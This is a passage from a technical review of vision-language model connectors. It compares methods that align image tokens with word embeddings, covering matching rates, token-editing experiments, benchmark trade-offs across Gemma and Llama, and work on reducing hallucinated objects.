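The matching rate is a better measure of meaning. At each layer, Kravets and colleagues took the three autoencoder directions that responded most strongly to an image and asked a language model whether at least one of their labels described something in the picture. With the encoder DINOv2 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the rate tripled on average. For comparison, VISTA reached 63 per cent on images like its training data and 58 per cent on the sketches and paintings. Only one of the three labels at each layer has to match, so the test is much looser than checking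 whether every token matches its own patch.

They also tested whether the model uses this alignment. In 100 photographs, they took the image tokens covering one object and added the autoencoder's direction for a different object. In one example, the model then described a cat on a couch as a dog on a couch with a pillow. With DINOv2 and the small Gemma, 59 of the 100 replacements worked without the model inventing other details, compared with 3 for the connector without the extra term. LatentLens, by contrast, did not show whether the words it finds near image tokens affect a model's output.

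The same experiment failed with CLIP, where clean replacements fell from 16 to 7. In CLIP, the tokens that respond to an object are often in the wrong place in the picture, so editing the patches that show the object does little. Shorter image tokens could also explain part of the success with DINOv2, since the researchers added directions of the same strength in both cases.

The cost in accuracy depended on the language model:

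| Language model | Encoder | GQA, without → with the term | POPE, without → with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | CLIP | 43.0 → 41.0 | 81.6 → 79.3 |
| | DINOv2 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 76.6 → 76.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | CLIP | 49.6 → 44.2 | 83.1 → 76.4 |
| | DINOv2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.8 → 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CLIP | 41.3 → 44.5 | 76.3 → 79.2 |
| | DINOv2 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 76.6 → 84.2 |

Both scores fell in every combination with Gemma and rose in every combination with Llama, including those with a third encoder, I-JEPA. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the constraint takes up capacity that small models can't spare. But with CLIP, scores fell more for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma than for the 2-billion-parameter one.

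Another explanation is that the Llama connector had trained badly without the extra term. Llama 3.1 8B scored no better on GQA than a Gemma model a quarter of its size, so it had more room for improvement. If so, a text-based constraint helps when ordinary training has gone badly and slightly hurts performance when it has gone well.

The researchers also varied how many layers the term covers, using DINOv2 with the small Gemma. The matching rate rose as the term covered more layers, then fell slightly when it covered all of them. They chose the first five layers because that setting kept benchmark scores closest to those of the unconstrained model.

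### What words leave out

There are far more ways for an image patch to look than there are words in a language. For example, pulling the embeddings of two dogs with different markings towards "dog" could erase the markings. Jiang and colleagues warn that their own method may lose visual information by guiding the connector towards words, and that matching every view of an object to one averaged word embedding may limit what the language model can express.

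Their method doesn't necessarily cause such a loss. The extra term acts on the average of an object's tokens, so individual tokens can still differ. At a cosine similarity of 0.56, 69 per cent of a vector's squared length still lies in directions other than the label's. The patch-aligned connector's vectors also occupied the equivalent of only about 3 directions, compared with 8 for the standard connector, yet most benchmark scores rose. Either the benchmarks test little of what was lost with that spread, or the detail survived in directions that add little to this count.

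Replacing image tokens entirely with words loses detail. *BASIC* (2025) replaced each of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens with its nearest word embedding and asked the model to describe the picture. The descriptions still fitted the pictures but were of lower quality. The evidence consists of examples, which are consistent with the idea that single words can convey the gist of an image but not its details.

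AlignVLM's averages are less restrictive than single words but more restrictive than free vectors, and the evidence on what information they lose is mixed. When the researchers added random noise to the patch embeddings, the perceptron's average score fell from 53.1 to 27.5, while AlignVLM's fell only from 58.8 to 57.1. This robustness helps if small variations in a patch embedding are noise, but it could hurt if they represent detail.

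In a test of fine detail, models had to restore partly covered text from the slivers of letters still visible. The new connector beat the perceptron by 14 per cent on the easy version and 10 per cent on the hard one. It identified "accounting" from the visible part of the "g". But models can also do well on this task by guessing a likely word from context, and word averages may help with that too.

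Names are a stricter test because context helps less. The new connector read "Gorden" as "Garden" and "Llanengan" as "Llanongan", and the researchers suggest that it favours common words. "Llanongan" is not a common word, though, and the perceptron made the same kind of mistake, reading "Ardingly College", which the new connector read correctly, as "Ardington College". Showing which connector reads rare names better would require measuring accuracy separately for rare and common words, not just a few chosen examples.

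In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue most directly against close alignment. They argue that training gives image tokens a strong component common to all text, which obscures visual detail and leads models to describe objects that often appear together in text but are absent from the picture. They criticise AlignVLM for encouraging this.

To remove the component, they found the directions along which caption embeddings vary most, k₁ to k_K, and subtracted them from each image token v:

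new token = v − Σ ((v − m) · kᵢ) kᵢ,

where m is the average text vector. This needs no training.

| Model | Invented objects, share of mentions | Real objects mentioned | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.8% → 13.0% | 77.9% → 75.1% | 82.8 → 83.8 | 62.0 → 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.4% → 8.2% | 67.1% → 67.5% | 87.3 → 88.4 | 81.1 → 83.3 |

The descriptions contained fewer invented objects, and the general scores rose by 1 to 2 points. LLaVA-1.5's descriptions also included fewer of the objects actually present, so some of its improvement may come from including fewer objects overall. Saini and colleagues then fine-tuned only the connector on captions, using the same subtraction to remove two directions. This scored 1.7 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on two captioning benchmarks.

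When Saini and colleagues removed the component that all text shares from the image tokens, the tokens matched fitting words better. In late layers, the logit lens mostly gave words such as "a" and "in" for the unmodified tokens, and words such as "bench" and "doorway" for the modified ones. Similarly, the hub words disappeared when Krojer and colleagues subtracted the averages. The harm seems to come from resembling text in general, so the results don't show that matching image tokens to the right words is harmful. Saini and colleagues didn't test any models with a connector like AlignVLM's, but its tokens could contain a lot of the shared component, because a weighted average of many words lies close to the average word.

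Yoon and colleagues found that models can also improve when an extra loss term keeps image tokens closer to a vision encoder's features. Jiang and colleagues pulled the tokens towards words instead, and scores also rose. Both methods train the image tokens directly, which the caption loss does not, and this may matter more than whether the tokens are pulled towards vision features or words. Testing this would require training the same model with each term alone and with both, then comparing the results on the same benchmarks.

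Suharitdamrong and colleagues combined two designs in a hybrid model. It places image tokens in the input sequence, where they merge with text, and also feeds image features into every layer's attention step, where they stay separate from the text. The hybrid beat both single designs on most benchmarks, but it also doubles the number of image vectors the language model has to process, so the gain may come partly from the extra capacity.

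The same team removed text-heavy pictures from the training data of all their designs. The standard design, which puts image tokens in the input sequence, then did worse on nearly every benchmark, including those with little text in the pictures. The designs that keep image features separate lost less and improved on several tests. Merging image tokens with text may help a model learn from pictures of text, and so may help most on documents, although the researchers again credit the attention among image tokens.
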